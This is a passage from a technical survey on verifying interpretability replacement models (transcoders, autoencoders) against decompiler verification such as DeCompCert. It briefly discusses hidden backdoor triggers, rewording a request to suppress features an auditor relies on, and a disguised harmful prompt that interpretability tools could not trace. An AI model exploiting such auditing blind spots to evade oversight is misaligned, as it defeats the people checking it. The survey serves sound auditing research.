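| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.0185 | 0.0089 | 0.0406 |
| Pythia-1.4B, transcoder | 0.0278 | 0.0300 | 0.0354 |
| Pythia-1.4B, autoencoder | 0.0216 | 0.0170 | 0.0252 |

The hallucination prompts gave the largest change in every row. The financial filings gave a smaller change than web text in three of the four rows, so text that looks specialised to a person isn't necessarily harder to reconstruct. The largest value, 0.0473, is a change of only about 5% in the typical probability of the right token. But errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average loss. The table also has no column for the original training distribution, so we can't tell how much of each value is due to the unfamiliar text.

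Lim and colleagues tested a repair that left the features' activations alone and refitted the decoder vectors to about 2,000 activations from the new text. On the hallucination prompts, this reduced the change in loss from 0.0473 to 0.0014 for the GPT-2 transcoder, but only from 0.0354 to 0.0276 for the Pythia transcoder. A mismatch between the old decoder and the new text may therefore explain most of the error for GPT-2 and much less for Pythia, though this evidence is indirect. Refitting on ordinary text would have been a useful control, since it might have reduced the error on that text too.

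*FaithfulSAE* (2025) trains autoencoders on several datasets and tests each one on all of them, so every result on unfamiliar text can be compared with one on familiar text. Few measurements of this kind seem to have been published for transcoders on chat prompts, foreign-language prompts or prompts that set off a backdoor (different behavior that somebody has trained a model to show when it sees a secret trigger). A researcher who relies on a transcoder for such prompts will probably have to measure its fidelity on them first.

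### Rewording the prompt

A small change to an ordinary sentence can also be a demanding test. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined whether a reconstruction's most active features stay the same when a sentence is reworded. They took sentences from Wikipedia, chose a target word with several meanings in each, and changed only the words before it, at three levels:

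- Minor: replace one content word with a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database.
- Medium: replace all the content words before the target with synonyms.
- Major: have a language model rephrase the sentence but keep the target word.

They compared the 20 most active features at the target word before and after the change. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 20 share 14 features, the index is 14/26, or 0.54. The table shows the average across layers.

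| Model and reconstruction | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B, autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B, transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
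| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

In every row, the overlap fell with each level of rewording. Transcoders were much more stable than autoencoders in GPT-2 but less stable in Gemma 2 2B, so neither type is more stable in general.

These figures don't describe the reworded sentences themselves. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for all the rewordings and took the range of every coordinate, which defines a box. They then searched the box for the point with the least overlap. Two sentences define two opposite corners of such a box, but with GPT-2's 768 coordinates the box has $2^{768}$ corners, and most of its points probably match no sentence at all. The overlap for real rewordings could be considerably higher. (They also use the box to prove limits on reconstruction error, a method that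 belongs with equivalence proofs.)

Their main example, a request to explain how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment, has the same problem. They say that a minor change, such as replacing "someone" with "somebody", removes the biology features from the eight most active. But they found this result by searching the box for a point that suppressed those features, and they don't show that the sentence with "somebody" has the same effect. The example is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that rephrasing a request could mislead an auditor.

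Ladner and Althoff caution that in their experiments, GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction on 21% of the minor rewordings. If the model computes something different, a faithful reconstruction should show different features. Some of the rewordings may also have changed the meaning, since a synonym may fit only one of a word's senses.

A more direct test would run the network on the reworded sentences themselves and keep those on which the MLP's output barely changed. If the transcoder's features changed substantially on these, the instability would come from the transcoder, not the network. The tester should also measure reconstruction error on the same sentences, because a transcoder whose features never changed would pass this test without explaining anything about the MLP.

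### Matching the test set to the claim

Suppose an auditor wants to use a replacement model to study how a chatbot refuses requests for dangerous chemistry in five languages. The test set could follow from the claim in these steps:

1. Write down which inputs the claim covers, which output to compare, and what counts as a failure. Here, the inputs are chemistry requests in the chatbot's usual format, and a failure is a request that one model refuses and the other answers.
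2. Sample each language separately. With 300 clean tests per language, the auditor can bound each failure rate at 1%. A mixed set of 300, with 60 in each language, gives a bound of only 5% for each. For all five 1% bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 460 clean tests per language.
3. Check how often the original shows the behaviour. If it refuses only ten of the 300 requests in one language, those ten can bound the failure rate among refusals at no better than 26%.
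4. Run the same measurements on ordinary text. If the error is just as high there, the unusual prompts aren't the cause.
5. Search for failures as well as sampling. For a binary, the auditor would start with branches that no test has run and constants that the program compares with its input. For a network, the search could include rewordings, known attacks and other formats. If hidden triggers are a concern, the auditor can plant a known one in a copy of the model, build a replacement model for the copy, and see whether it reproduces the triggered behaviour. Success would not show that it can reproduce an unknown trigger.
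6. Report the failures from the search separately from the random sample. The auditor chose those inputs because they were likely to fail, so they can't be used to estimate how often failures occur.

No number of clean samples is enough to show that a failure never happens. The auditor has to either prove that no input in a stated range causes the failure, or claim only a failure rate on the kinds of input tested.

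## Proving equivalence instead of sampling it

A proof can cover every input in a stated range, including the one secret key that 10,000 random tests would probably miss. Proving that a whole decompiler is always right would be very hard, partly because it has to guess what the compiler discarded. Translation validation avoids this by checking each output separately. One tool proposes a translation, and a separate checker accepts it only if it can prove that the translation behaves like the program it came from. Only the checker has to be right, because a bug in the proposing tool may lead to a rejection but can't get a wrong translation accepted.

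Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman introduced translation validation for compilers in 1998, and Necula applied it to GCC in 2000. Its best-known use on a complete program is on seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Researchers had already proved that seL4's C source follows its specification, but a compiler bug could still have made the running kernel violate it. Sewell, Myreen and Klein closed most of this gap in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013). They translated GCC's machine code into mathematical functions, proved the translation faithful, and used automated solvers to show that the functions do only what the C source allows. The result covered the roughly 9,500 lines of C in the earlier proof, but not the kernel's hand-written assembly.

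Sewell and colleagues had both the source and the binary, but a decompiler has only the binary, so it also has to produce a candidate source.

### How a simulation proof works

Many of these proofs establish a *forward simulation*. The checker needs a relation that pairs states of the reconstruction with states of the original, and the relation must have three properties:

1. *Start.* Each starting state of the reconstruction is paired with a starting state of the original.
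2. *Step.* When the reconstruction takes a step from a paired state, the original can take some number of steps, possibly none, that have the same visible effects and lead to another paired state.
3. *End.* When the reconstruction finishes, the original finishes with the same result.

Priya, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeCompCert*, illustrate part of their decompiler with a function that adds two numbers. In simplified form, the original is:

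```
X19 := X0
stack[0] := X1
X20 := stack[0]
X0 := X19 + X20
return X0
```

The reconstruction drops the shuffling between registers and memory:

```
r3 := r1 + r2
return r3
```

At the start, the relation is `r1 = X0` and `r2 = X1`. The reconstruction then does the addition in one step, which the original matches with four. After these steps, `X19` holds `r1`, both `stack[0]` and `X20` hold `r2`, and `X0` holds `r1 + r2`, so the relation `r3 = X0` pairs the states again. Both programs return that value. The proof doesn't depend on particular numbers, so it covers every pair of inputs. If the reconstruction had subtracted instead, the proof would fail at the second property, because `X0` would not equal `r3`.

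Letting the original take no steps creates a loophole. If the reconstruction began with an endless empty loop, the original could match each pass through the loop by taking no steps, and the states would stay paired forever even though only the original returns. To prevent this, the proof assigns a non-negative integer to each pair of states and requires it to decrease whenever the original takes no steps. The integer can't decrease forever, so the original must eventually take a step.

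### DeCompCert

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output preserves the behaviour of the source. It translates C through a series of intermediate languages. DeCompCert takes CompCert's assembly for 64-bit ARM processors and goes through those languages in reverse, in nine passes:

| Reverse pass | What it recovers | How its output is checked |
|---|---|---|
| Asm to Mach | Simpler machine instructions | Rerun the compiler pass |
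| Mach to Linear | Named stack slots | Rerun the compiler pass |
| Linear to LTL | Control-flow graph | Proved for all inputs |
| LTL to RTL | Variables in place of registers | CompCert's own register-allocation checker |
| RTL to CminorSel | Expressions and statements | Proved for all inputs |
| CminorSel to Cminor | Operations independent of the processor | Proved for all inputs |
| Cminor to Csharpminor | Local variables with addresses | Rerun the compiler pass |
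| Csharpminor to Clight | Types | Rerun the compiler pass |
| Clight to Csyntax | C source | Rerun the compiler passes |

The second pass, for example, uses rerunning to find how much stack memory a function needs for its own data. CompCert rounds up the size of the whole stack frame, so several data sizes can give the same frame. DeCompCert runs CompCert's forward pass on each candidate size, from largest to smallest, and accepts the first one whose output is exactly the code it started from. CompCert's existing proof then guarantees that the candidate and that code behave alike, so DeCompCert needs no new argument about stack layouts.

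Requiring identical output would sometimes reject good reconstructions. For the database program SQLite, the final comparison failed because of seven assignments to small integer types. Priya and colleagues therefore allow a fixed list of rewrites in the later passes, each with its own proof. A last check reruns the whole chain on a single set of candidates, so the search can't combine valid steps from different attempts.

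If DeCompCert accepts a C program $P_C$ as the reconstruction of an assembly program $P_A$, the theorem is

$$P_C \Downarrow B_C \;\Longrightarrow\; \exists B_A.\;\; P_A \Downarrow B_A \;\text{ and }\; B_C \preceq B_A,$$

where $P \Downarrow B$ means that program $P$ can show the observable behaviour $B$. The symbol $\preceq$ means that the two behaviours are the same unless the C program runs into something the C language leaves undefined. From that point on, the assembly program may do anything. The theorem applies to every accepted output, however the search found it. If the search fails, DeCompCert returns no certified C at all.

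### How often the search succeeds

The main obstacle is recovering each function's signature, which is the number and types of its arguments and the type of its result. Assembly doesn't determine the signature uniquely, since a 64-bit value could be an integer or a pointer. Priya and colleagues tested DeCompCert on code from 16 applications, divided into units that are mostly single source files. The first four rows are for unoptimised code.

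| Information about signatures | Units accepted |
|---|---|
| DeCompCert's own inference | 1,874 of 3,164 (59.2%) |
| With declarations of system functions | 2,218 of 3,164 (70.1%) |
| With suggestions from Hex-Rays as well | 2,407 of 3,164 (76.1%) |
| Combined runs, with longer searches and later improvements | 2,606 of 3,164 (82.4%) |
| Exact signatures supplied | 3,173 of 3,173 (100%) |

Hex-Rays's suggestions aren't guaranteed to be correct, but they are safe to use here because they only affect which candidates the search tries. Priya and colleagues treat 76.1% as the main result and 82.4%, which combines runs with different procedures and time limits, as secondary.

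The 100% held with optimisation too, but it may not carry over to new programs. Priya and colleagues froze the tool and then got newer versions of two projects, Lua and zlib. With signatures supplied, DeCompCert accepted all 49 unoptimised units but only 7 of the 49 optimised ones. They don't explain the drop. They may have fitted the passes to the main test programs, which include earlier versions of both projects, or the frozen tool may have been less complete than the final one. The drop limits the tool's coverage, but the theorem still holds for the seven units it accepted.

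### What an accepted output doesn't guarantee

*Undefined behaviour* is probably the most important limit for a security analyst. Dividing by zero gives zero on a 64-bit ARM processor but is undefined in C. DeCompCert can accept `x / y` for a division instruction even though an analyst can't learn from the C what the binary does when `y` is 0. Writing past the end of an array is also undefined, so the theorem gives the least information about the kind of error that attackers exploit.

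If someone also proves that the reconstructed C never does anything undefined, the theorem becomes an exact equivalence. Priya and colleagues did this for one small checksum program by having a proof checker go through all 97 possible states. For larger programs, such a proof may often be impossible. They took 23 reconstructions that had passed ordinary tests and ran them in an interpreter that stops at undefined behaviour, and 15 got stuck or did something undefined.

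Signatures can also be wrong in an accepted output, because the theorem relates the C to the assembly after DeCompCert has assigned types to it. Only 112 of the 1,198 accepted units that could be compared with the original had signatures that all matched. A wrong signature may be harmless, for example if no caller uses the result, but the proof doesn't show that it is. The proof also doesn't cover the parser that reads the assembly or the printer that writes the C. DeCompCert accepted 27 of 30 small programs in a test, but CompCert couldn't parse the printed C for three of the 27.

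The reconstructions are also hard to read. They contain four times as many tokens as the original source and 17 times as many local variables, and they replace loops and `switch` statements with `goto`. An analyst could read the output of Ghidra or a learned decompiler and use DeCompCert's version to check important details.

DeCompCert works only on assembly from CompCert, and most software is built with other compilers. FoxDec, an earlier decompiler built around soundness, accepts a wider range of x86-64 binaries. But according to Priya and colleagues, the version that produces C needs function signatures and header files, excludes indirect branches and sometimes needs human help.

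### Proving a bound for one transcoder

A checker for transcoders can't ask for identical behaviour, because a transcoder is an approximation. Ladner and Althoff ask instead whether its error stays below a limit. A transcoder TC is *δ-equivalent* to an MLP on a set of inputs $\mathcal{H}$ if

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{H}.$$

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest difference in any single coordinate. Unlike an average error, δ therefore bounds the error in every coordinate on every input in the set. The set is the box of activations around a sentence and its rewordings, described in the previous section.

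The box contains infinitely many points, so the verifier can't try them all. It treats the MLP and the transcoder as a single network that outputs their difference and works out a range that must contain every possible output. For example, suppose the input $x$ is a single number between −1 and 3, the MLP computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$, and the transcoder computes $0.9\,\text{ReLU}(x)$.

1. The verifier replaces the curve with a straight line and an error range. For these inputs, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ always lies between $0.75x$ and $0.75x + 0.75$.
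2. The MLP's output is therefore $0.75x$ plus an unknown amount between 0 and 0.75. The transcoder's is $0.675x$ plus an unknown amount between 0 and 0.675.
3. Subtracting gives $0.075x$ plus an unknown amount between −0.675 and 0.75.
4. Over the whole range of $x$, this lies between −0.75 and 0.975, so the verifier has proved δ-equivalence for δ = 0.975.

The true maximum difference is only 0.3, at $x = 3$. The proved bound is looser because the verifier treats the two unknown amounts as independent, although they rise and fall together. Ladner and Althoff therefore also search for inputs that produce a large difference. If the search finds a difference of 0.3 and the verifier proves a bound of 0.975, the smallest valid δ is between the two.

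For the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, they report these medians for a sparse autoencoder:

| Rewording | Largest difference found | Proved bound | Undecided features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.055 | 0.225 | 5,336 |
| Medium | 0.097 | 0.727 | 100,559 |
| Major | 0.187 | 1.935 | 131,037 |

This autoencoder keeps only the 32 most active of its 131,072 features. A feature is undecided if the verifier can't determine whether it would be among the 32 for every point in the box. For major rewordings, nearly all features are undecided, and the proved bound is ten times the largest difference found.

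In GPT-2, the proved bound for the first layer's autoencoder was below 1. Bounds were generally larger for transcoders, which have to imitate a computation instead of copying their input. Bounds also grew in later layers. The largest differences found grew too, so a weak verifier can't fully explain this. Ladner and Althoff conclude that the later layers are arguably too unfaithful to interpret. But δ is an absolute error, and activations in many transformers get larger with depth. Dividing δ by the typical size of the output at each layer would show how much of the growth is a real loss of accuracy.

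### Training for a tighter bound

Ladner and Althoff also retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder to keep the whole range of possible errors small as well as the error on the original sentences. This lowered the proved bound by about 90%. It remained large for many sentences, with a median of about 50 and a value above 870 for a quarter of them. In a second experiment, they used boxes of a fixed size in place of those built from rewordings:

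| Box radius | Median bound, standard autoencoder | Median bound, after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

Retraining lowered the bound for every box except the smallest, where the bound nearly tripled. Retraining also made reconstruction of the original sentences slightly worse. The 90% figure is therefore specific to one autoencoder and to boxes of a certain size, and transcoders may respond differently.

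A small error doesn't guarantee stable features. To prove that a feature stays among the 20 most active, the verifier finds its lowest possible value in the box and counts the other features that could reach that value. If there are fewer than 20, the feature must stay in the top 20. Even after retraining, the verifier could prove this for only two or three of the top 20. The others might also stay there, since the method assumes that all the competing features could reach their highest values at once, but an auditor has no guarantee of it. The retrained autoencoder also has only 14 active features on an average sentence, so a list of 20 must sometimes include inactive ones.

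### Proofs about circuits

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply similar methods to circuits, the parts of a network that researchers think are responsible for a behaviour. They fix everything outside the circuit to constant values. The verifier then tries to prove that, for every input in a region, the outputs of the circuit and the full network stay within δ of each other. They can also let the parts outside the circuit vary over all the values they could take on a range of inputs, which tests whether the result depends on the chosen constants.

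Hadad and colleagues prefer small circuits, and they show that a circuit can be larger than necessary even when no single component can be removed. In their toy example, three components together compute $x_2$, and removing any one of them breaks the result, but removing two at once leaves a single component that computes $x_2$ by itself. They report much stronger guarantees than standard circuit-finding methods give, but only for image models. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead proves that the circuit a method finds stays stable when the example data changes, but only for a stated dataset and kind of change.

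### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used an explanation of how a network works to prove a minimum for its accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are only $64^4$ possible inputs, about 17 million, so they could run all of them and get the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the models. A larger model would have far too many inputs for this, so they looked for proofs that need less computation because they use knowledge of how the model works.

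The attention head gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies the numbers it attends to. Gross and colleagues used the model's structure to prove that if it is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the full input, which leaves far fewer cases to check. Proofs that need less computation simplify the model further and assume the worst possible value for everything the explanation leaves out.

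| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement for adding up errors | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Simplify one component and bound its error crudely | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

The second proof takes about one four-millionth of the compute of the first, and its figure is less than five percentage points lower. The last proof is valid but useless. All five proofs are about the same accurate models, so a low figure reflects a weak proof.

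The proved accuracy can also be used to grade the explanation. Among proofs that needed similar amounts of computation, the bound tended to be tighter when the simplified attention pattern was closer to the real one. The trend was moderate, with closeness accounting for 41% of the variation in the clearest case.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a general way to judge mechanistic explanations, and cites follow-up work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Work by Hadad and colleagues (2026) and by Ladner and Althoff (2026) instead uses general-purpose verifiers to prove closeness in small regions, without needing an explanation to build the proof. Both approaches are difficult to scale.

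### Why replacement models have no formal standard

One difficulty is that a transcoder only approximates the layer it replaces, so someone has to decide how small δ must be. DeCompCert avoids this because it can check whether two programs match exactly when it reruns a compiler pass. For a transcoder, a bound on the model's final scores would be more useful than a bound on one layer's output, which doesn't settle whether the model's answer could change. If no token's score changes by more than δ, the top token stays the same as long as it leads the next by more than 2δ. For the earlier predictions with leads of 0.12 and 4.6, δ would have to be below 0.06 and 2.3 respectively.

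*Bounds also grow with depth.* In the earlier example of 17 layers, errors of size 1 at each layer could add up to about 4 or about 40, depending on their directions and on whether later layers amplified them. A proof has to allow for the worst case unless someone can show why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues had this problem even with a single-layer model. They approximated four matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined. Their bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and too loose to prove anything about accuracy. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

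Ladner and Althoff haven't yet connected their bounds across layers either. They build a separate box for each layer from sampled activations, and haven't proved that one layer's outputs stay inside the next layer's box. They propose to check this, but the boxes are still too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2. Even a successful check would cover only the original model's activations. In a full replacement model, errors from earlier transcoders could push later inputs outside their boxes, so a proof would have to account for those errors too.

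*There is no agreed set of inputs.* A proof about a C program can cover every input because the language defines what the program does with each one. For language models, researchers have to choose which inputs the proof covers. A large box around a sentence contains many points that no text produces, which makes the bound looser than necessary, but a small box may leave out text that matters.

There is no agreed formal definition of "same mechanism", and δ-equivalence doesn't provide one. Suppose an MLP outputs $x_1 + x_2$, and both inputs are always positive. One transcoder has separate features for $x_1$ and $x_2$, while another has a single feature for their sum. Both match the MLP perfectly, so δ is 0 for each, but their attribution graphs would differ.

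Simulation proofs wouldn't fully solve this problem either. For inputs that don't overflow, a proof could pair the 50,000-step loop in the first section with Clang's single multiplication by letting the binary take no steps while the loop counts down its remaining ones. The proof would show that the two return the same sum, but not that they compute it the same way. To rule out such pairings, a standard would have to limit how many steps one program may take for each step of the other and state which intermediate values must correspond.

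### What a standard would have to specify

These requirements are an inference from the software proofs and from the gaps in the work on networks. A usable certificate for a replacement model would need to state:

1. *The exact models.* This includes the weights, the numerical precision, which layers are replaced and whether error terms are added back. A certificate for one transcoder wouldn't cover a replacement model that uses 17 of them.
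2. *The inputs.* The certificate should define them as text where possible, and explain how any box of activations relates to that text.
3. *The comparison.* It might cover one layer's output, the final scores or the top token. The tolerance should be small enough to support the claim that the auditor wants to make.
4. *How the layers fit together.* The proof has to show that each layer's possible outputs, including accumulated errors, stay within the range assumed for the next.
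5. *What counts as the same mechanism*, if the claim is about mechanism. The certificate could name particular features and require that changing them has nearly the same effect in both models. A claim about outputs alone wouldn't need this.
6. *What the proof takes for granted.* For DeCompCert this includes the assembly parser and the choice of signatures. For a network it would include the verifier and any difference between exact arithmetic and the rounded arithmetic of real hardware.
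7. *The result when the proof fails.* The checker should then issue no certificate. It should also report the worst difference that a search could find, so that a reader can tell a loose bound from a bad transcoder.

If the set of inputs is small enough, an auditor can prove that two models agree on it without a verifier, by running both models on every input. For example, a claim that covers 30 prompt templates with 200 possible names in each covers only 6,000 prompts. Running them all settles whether the models agree on those prompts, but not on prompts with other names, as long as the auditor uses the software and hardware settings that the claim covers. Gross and colleagues used this method for their first proof, and it works for a model of any size.

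## Reading the marks of what was not recovered

DeCompCert returns no certified code when it can't complete a proof. Other decompilers usually print what they recovered and mark some of the gaps with a warning, a placeholder or a block of untranslated assembly. Researchers who trace a network's computation similarly use error nodes to represent whatever a transcoder failed to reproduce. These marks help a reader decide where to look first, but they are much weaker evidence that the unmarked parts are right.

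### Warnings and placeholders in decompiled code

Zou and colleagues give the example of a function that takes a small record and checks whether one of its fields is −1. Ghidra's version includes these lines:

```c
undefined8 in_RDI;
iStack20 = in_RDI >> 0x20;
if (iStack20 == -1) {
```

The type `undefined8` means eight bytes of unknown type. The variable `in_RDI` holds whatever was in the processor register RDI when the function started. Shifting it right by 0x20, or 32 bits, keeps only the upper half. An analyst can infer that the caller passed part of the record in RDI and that the field is in the upper four bytes. The odd names are a sign that Ghidra misunderstood how the record reaches the function.

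The cause was the debugging information in the binary. In a second example, that information listed a function once with two parameters and once with one. Ghidra printed the function with no parameters and a warning that "parameter storage is locked", which suggests that it treated the parameters as settled instead of inferring them from the code. In a third, the debugging information listed the parameters in two different orders, and Ghidra printed them in the wrong order. So the same source of error left a strange variable in the first function, a warning in the second and, as far as the example shows, no mark in the third.

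Decompilers commonly mark other kinds of gap too, though the wording differs between tools and versions.

| Mark | What the analyst can infer | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder type | The decompiler knows the value's size but not its type | How the program uses the value |
| Variable named after a register | The function's signature may be missing an argument | What callers put in that register |
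| Warning about bad instruction data | The decompiler may have read data as code, or may not support the instruction | The bytes at that address, and any code that depends on them |
| Unresolved jump | The printed function may leave out some of the code that the jump can reach | The table or calculation that gives the destination |
| Inline assembly | The decompiler left these instructions untranslated | The instructions themselves |

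A single line marking an unresolved jump can mean that a lot of code is missing. Compilers often turn a long `switch` statement into a table of addresses. The program calculates a position in the table, reads the address there and jumps to it. If the decompiler can't tell how long the table is, it doesn't know which code can run next and may leave whole cases out of the output.

Marked code can still be correct. For example, a function that copies eight bytes from one place to another behaves correctly whether or not the decompiler has identified what the bytes represent.

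Cleaning up the code can also remove a mark without fixing the problem. When D-Helix can't recover the type of an undefined variable, it declares the variable with a default type, such as `int`, so that the function will compile. That is reasonable because D-Helix goes on to compare behaviour. But a learned decompiler that refines Ghidra's output might replace `undefined8` with a specific type just because that type is common in similar code. The reader couldn't tell that the type was a guess, so it's worth keeping the unrefined output as well.

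Zou and colleagues point out that placeholders such as `undefined` are easy to spot, but other errors go unnoticed without testing. In one of their examples, a function that should return the result of `a < 26` returns `a`. In another, the `if` statement inside a loop is missing. Code with errors like these can still be valid C and look normal.

Zou and colleagues also cite a study in which 11 of 16 reverse engineers paid less attention to decompiled code because they expected errors. Such distrust doesn't help an analyst tell which of two clean-looking functions is wrong. Among the angr failures described earlier, the functions with no body were obviously wrong, but most of the sampled functions contained some code, and a reader could have missed their errors unless the code had other marks.

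### Error nodes and the exact match

A transcoder's errors are easier to locate, because a researcher can measure them on any prompt. Let $y$ be the MLP's true output at one layer and token, and $\hat{y}$ the transcoder's reconstruction. To build a local replacement model, the researcher freezes the attention patterns and normalisation at their values for that prompt and adds the error back as a constant:

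$$\hat{y} + e = \hat{y} + (y - \hat{y}) = y.$$

Every layer then passes on exactly what the original would have, so the final prediction matches too. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* contrasts this with the full replacement model, which uses the reconstructions without the correction.

Even a useless transcoder matches the original output exactly once its error is added back. If the true output is 10, a transcoder that gives 9 has an error of 1, and one that always gives 0 has an error of 10, so both sums are 10. An exact match therefore shows that the researcher added the errors correctly, but it is no evidence that anyone understands the computation.

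*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match also holds for only one prompt, because the error terms are specific to the input. If the true output on another prompt is 14 and the transcoder gives 12, adding the first prompt's error of 1 gives 13.

Decompiled code can pass a round trip for a similar reason, though this comparison is an inference. Suppose a decompiler translates most of a function into C but keeps a block of encryption instructions as inline assembly. The recompiled function runs the original instructions in that block, so a pass is no evidence that the decompiler recovered what they do. A function made up entirely of inline assembly could pass every test. DecFuzzer substitutes the original source for pieces that wouldn't compile, so a pass is no evidence about the decompiler's output for those pieces either. To avoid overstating the result, testers can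 report a separate pass rate for functions that contain no original code.

Retained assembly is still more useful than an error node, because it works for every input and an expert can read it. An error node is a list of numbers from one prompt, with no explanation of how the network produced them.

### Where error nodes appear in an attribution graph

An attribution graph for a prompt has nodes for the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens. The edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight, which depends on the frozen attention patterns. A feature's incoming edges sum to its input from the rest of the graph. Error nodes, which Ameisen and colleagues write "pop out of nowhere", have outgoing edges but no incoming ones.

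Missing incoming edges can also hide the importance of a feature that the transcoder did recover. Suppose a feature for "Paris" affects the answer mainly through a later MLP, and that layer's transcoder misses the effect. The graph assigns the effect to the layer's error node, with no edge from "Paris" to that node. A reader could conclude that the "Paris" feature hardly mattered.

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a harmful request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. The graph showed features related to refusal just before the answer, but almost all the nodes on the disguised text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They suggest that the text was too unlike ordinary prompts for the transcoder to handle well. The marks worked here, because a reader can see that the graph doesn't explain the refusal.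 But safety researchers would particularly want to understand this kind of prompt.

### The replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both start from each node's influence on the output:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge.
2. Divide each node's incoming edges by their total, so that they add up to 1.
3. Multiply the edges along a path to get the path's strength.
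4. Add up the strengths of all the paths from a node to the output to get its influence.

If $A$ is the matrix of edges after the second step, the influence of every node on every other is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I,$$

where $A$ covers paths of one step, $A^2$ paths of two steps, and so on. If the graph includes several possible next tokens, they are weighted by their probabilities.

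*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the two scores in words. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that travels all the way from the input tokens to the output without coming from an error node. The *completeness score* looks at each node's immediate inputs, finds the share that comes from features or tokens instead of errors, and averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. In symbols,

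$$R = \sum_{t \in \text{tokens}} I_t, \qquad C = \frac{\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \varepsilon_i)}{\sum_i I_i},$$

where $I_i$ is the influence of node $i$ (1 for the output itself) and $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of its inputs that comes from error nodes.

Take a graph with one token, one feature and two error nodes. The output gets 0.7 of its input from the feature and 0.3 from an error node. The feature gets 0.6 from the token and 0.4 from the other error node. There are three paths to the output:

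| Path | Strength |
|---|---|
| Token, feature, output | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 |
| Error node, feature, output | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 |
| Error node, output | 0.30 |

Only the top path starts from the token, so the replacement score is 0.42. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and gets 0.7 of its input from the feature. The feature has a weight of 0.7 and gets 0.6 of its input from the token. The score is

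$$\frac{1 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.6}{1 + 0.7} = \frac{1.12}{1.7} \approx 0.66.$$

This calculation averages only over nodes that have inputs. A program that also counted the token and error nodes, treating them as fully explained because they have no inputs, would give 0.79 for the same graph. Anyone comparing scores from two programs should check whether both handle these nodes the same way.

Scores with the same name can also measure different things. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses versions from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring attribution graphs. These versions count only features that belong to one of the graph's named groups. A low score may therefore reflect features that the transcoder recovered but nobody grouped.

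Because the calculation uses absolute values, the scores also don't show whether an error supports or opposes the prediction. If a feature adds 3 to a token's score and an error node adds or subtracts 1, their shares are 75% and 25% in both cases.

### What the example scores show

Ameisen and colleagues give scores for a prompt about interviews with an examiner. The 18-layer model completes this prompt with "telephone". Both transcoders had 10 million features in total.

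| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The replacement scores are far apart even though the completeness scores are nearly the same, and path length could explain much of the difference. If every node gets 80% of its input from features or tokens, a two-step path keeps 64% (0.8²) of the influence free of errors, while a four-step path keeps 41%. On a different prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones.

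So the cross-layer transcoder may score higher partly because its features combine several steps, not because it explains much more of each step. Combining steps in a way that misrepresents how the network works doesn't lower the replacement score.

One prompt isn't enough to show which design is better, but Ameisen and colleagues also compared averages over 260 prompts, without pruning. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders gave the biggest improvement. Adding features also helped, with diminishing returns.

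### How pruning changes the graph and its scores

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To make it readable, Ameisen and colleagues keep only the most influential nodes, enough to account for about 80% of the total influence. They then prune the edges between these nodes in a similar way, keeping about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

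When they score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors. For a prompt asking the model to complete an acronym, they report these results:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
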